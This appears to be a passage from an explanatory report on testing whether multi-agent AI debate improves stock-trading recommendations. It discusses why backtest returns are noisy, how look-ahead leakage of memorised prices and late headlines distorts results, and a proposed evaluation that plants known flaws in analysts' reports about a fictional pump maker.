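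Excluding HedgeFundAgent nearly eliminates the gap between the effects of design and model on Tesla returns. Changing the design moved returns over a range of about 42 percentage points on average, and changing the model moved them over about 40. TradeAgent depended heavily on its model, losing 38.7% with GPT-4.1 and gaining 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two months of trading is too short to show whether design or model matters more, and neither Miyazaki and colleagues nor Wang compared different debate structures.

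### Why returns are a poor test of whether debate finds flaws

A debate is supposed to expose weaknesses in a recommendation, but returns also depend on many other things, most obviously luck. Wang found that two runs of the same model differing only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

Comparing the same scenario with and without a change to the debate removes some of this noise, but not enough. In Huang and colleagues' paired runs, the difference in quarterly return had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If a debate added half a point a quarter, a developer would need about 140 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Huang and colleagues had 35 scenarios, which were not fully independent because they came from only 12 quarters.

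A system can also do well in a backtest by using information it should not have. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Remembering the past did not noticeably improve its trading in this test, but it might in a debate that involves more questions about each company.

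News can leak into a backtest as well. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, but this matching let it trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news that came out that evening. When each headline became available only after publication, the rule lost 0.07%. Xiao and colleagues limited their agents to data available up to each trading day, which doesn't rule out this error.

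Market exposure makes returns especially misleading for a system with a bear agent, because the system holds more cash when the bear wins more often. In one of Wang's experiments, keeping at least 30% in cash improved GPT-5.6 Luna's return by 11.9 points in 2022 and reduced it by 21.4 points in 2020. A bear that objected to everything could similarly improve returns in a falling market and reduce them in a recovery, without finding any flaws.

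Even a correct objection may not lead to a better return. Suppose the bear discovers that the water utility can cancel its contract with Halden, the fictional pump maker, and the manager decides not to buy. A rival then makes a takeover offer and the shares rise 30%. The bear's objection was correct, but the backtest counts the decision as a mistake. Something similar happened in Wang's data, where shares the agents held beat the market by 1.09% over the 20 trading days after bad news. Agents sold 31.4% of these shares when they could see the headlines and 31.2% when they couldn't, so seeing the news hardly affected what they sold.

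### A test with planted flaws

To test whether debate exposes weaknesses, a developer could plant known flaws in the analysts' reports. Each report would have a clean version and an altered one, so any consistent difference in the system's recommendations would come from the flaw. The flaws should vary in importance and in where an agent could find evidence of them.

| Change to Halden's reports | What a successful debate would do |
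|---|---|
| One report counts the $150 million contract as a single year's revenue, while another gives it as the five-year total | Identify the contradiction and make the manager less willing to buy |
| One report gives the three-month rise in the share price as 19%, and another as 18% | Correct the figure without changing the recommendation |
| No report mentions that the utility can cancel, but the contract does | Find the clause, if an agent can read the contract |
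| No change | Raise no false objection that changes the recommendation |

The developer would give the same reports to a manager working alone, a manager with a critic that may agree, and a manager with a bull and a bear. The manager working alone should get as much computation as the others, for example by checking the reports several times. A fourth version could run the bull and the bear on different models. For each version, the developer would record whether any agent identified the flaw, whether the manager's reasons mentioned it, and whether the recommendation changed. These results would show whether a failure came from the bear's search or the manager's judgment.

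This test would need far less data than comparing returns. Suppose the developer plants 100 flaws, and the manager finds 20 of them only with the debate and 5 only without it. If the debate made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The developer should also count false objections to the clean reports.

Wang used the same method to test a check for leaks of future information. He planted 48 leaks in recorded trading runs. On its usual settings, the check missed 12 of them, all in the 2026 runs, because it covered days when the agents weren't trading. Without the planted leaks, it would have appeared to work. After he moved the check to the trading days, it caught all 48 and raised no false alarms on the clean runs.

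Planted errors may be easier to spot than those models make on their own. A developer could reduce this problem by including real mistakes, such as the claims in AI-written investment memos that Luo and colleagues found to contradict company filings. The method doesn't work for disputes with no agreed answer, such as Halden's valuation.
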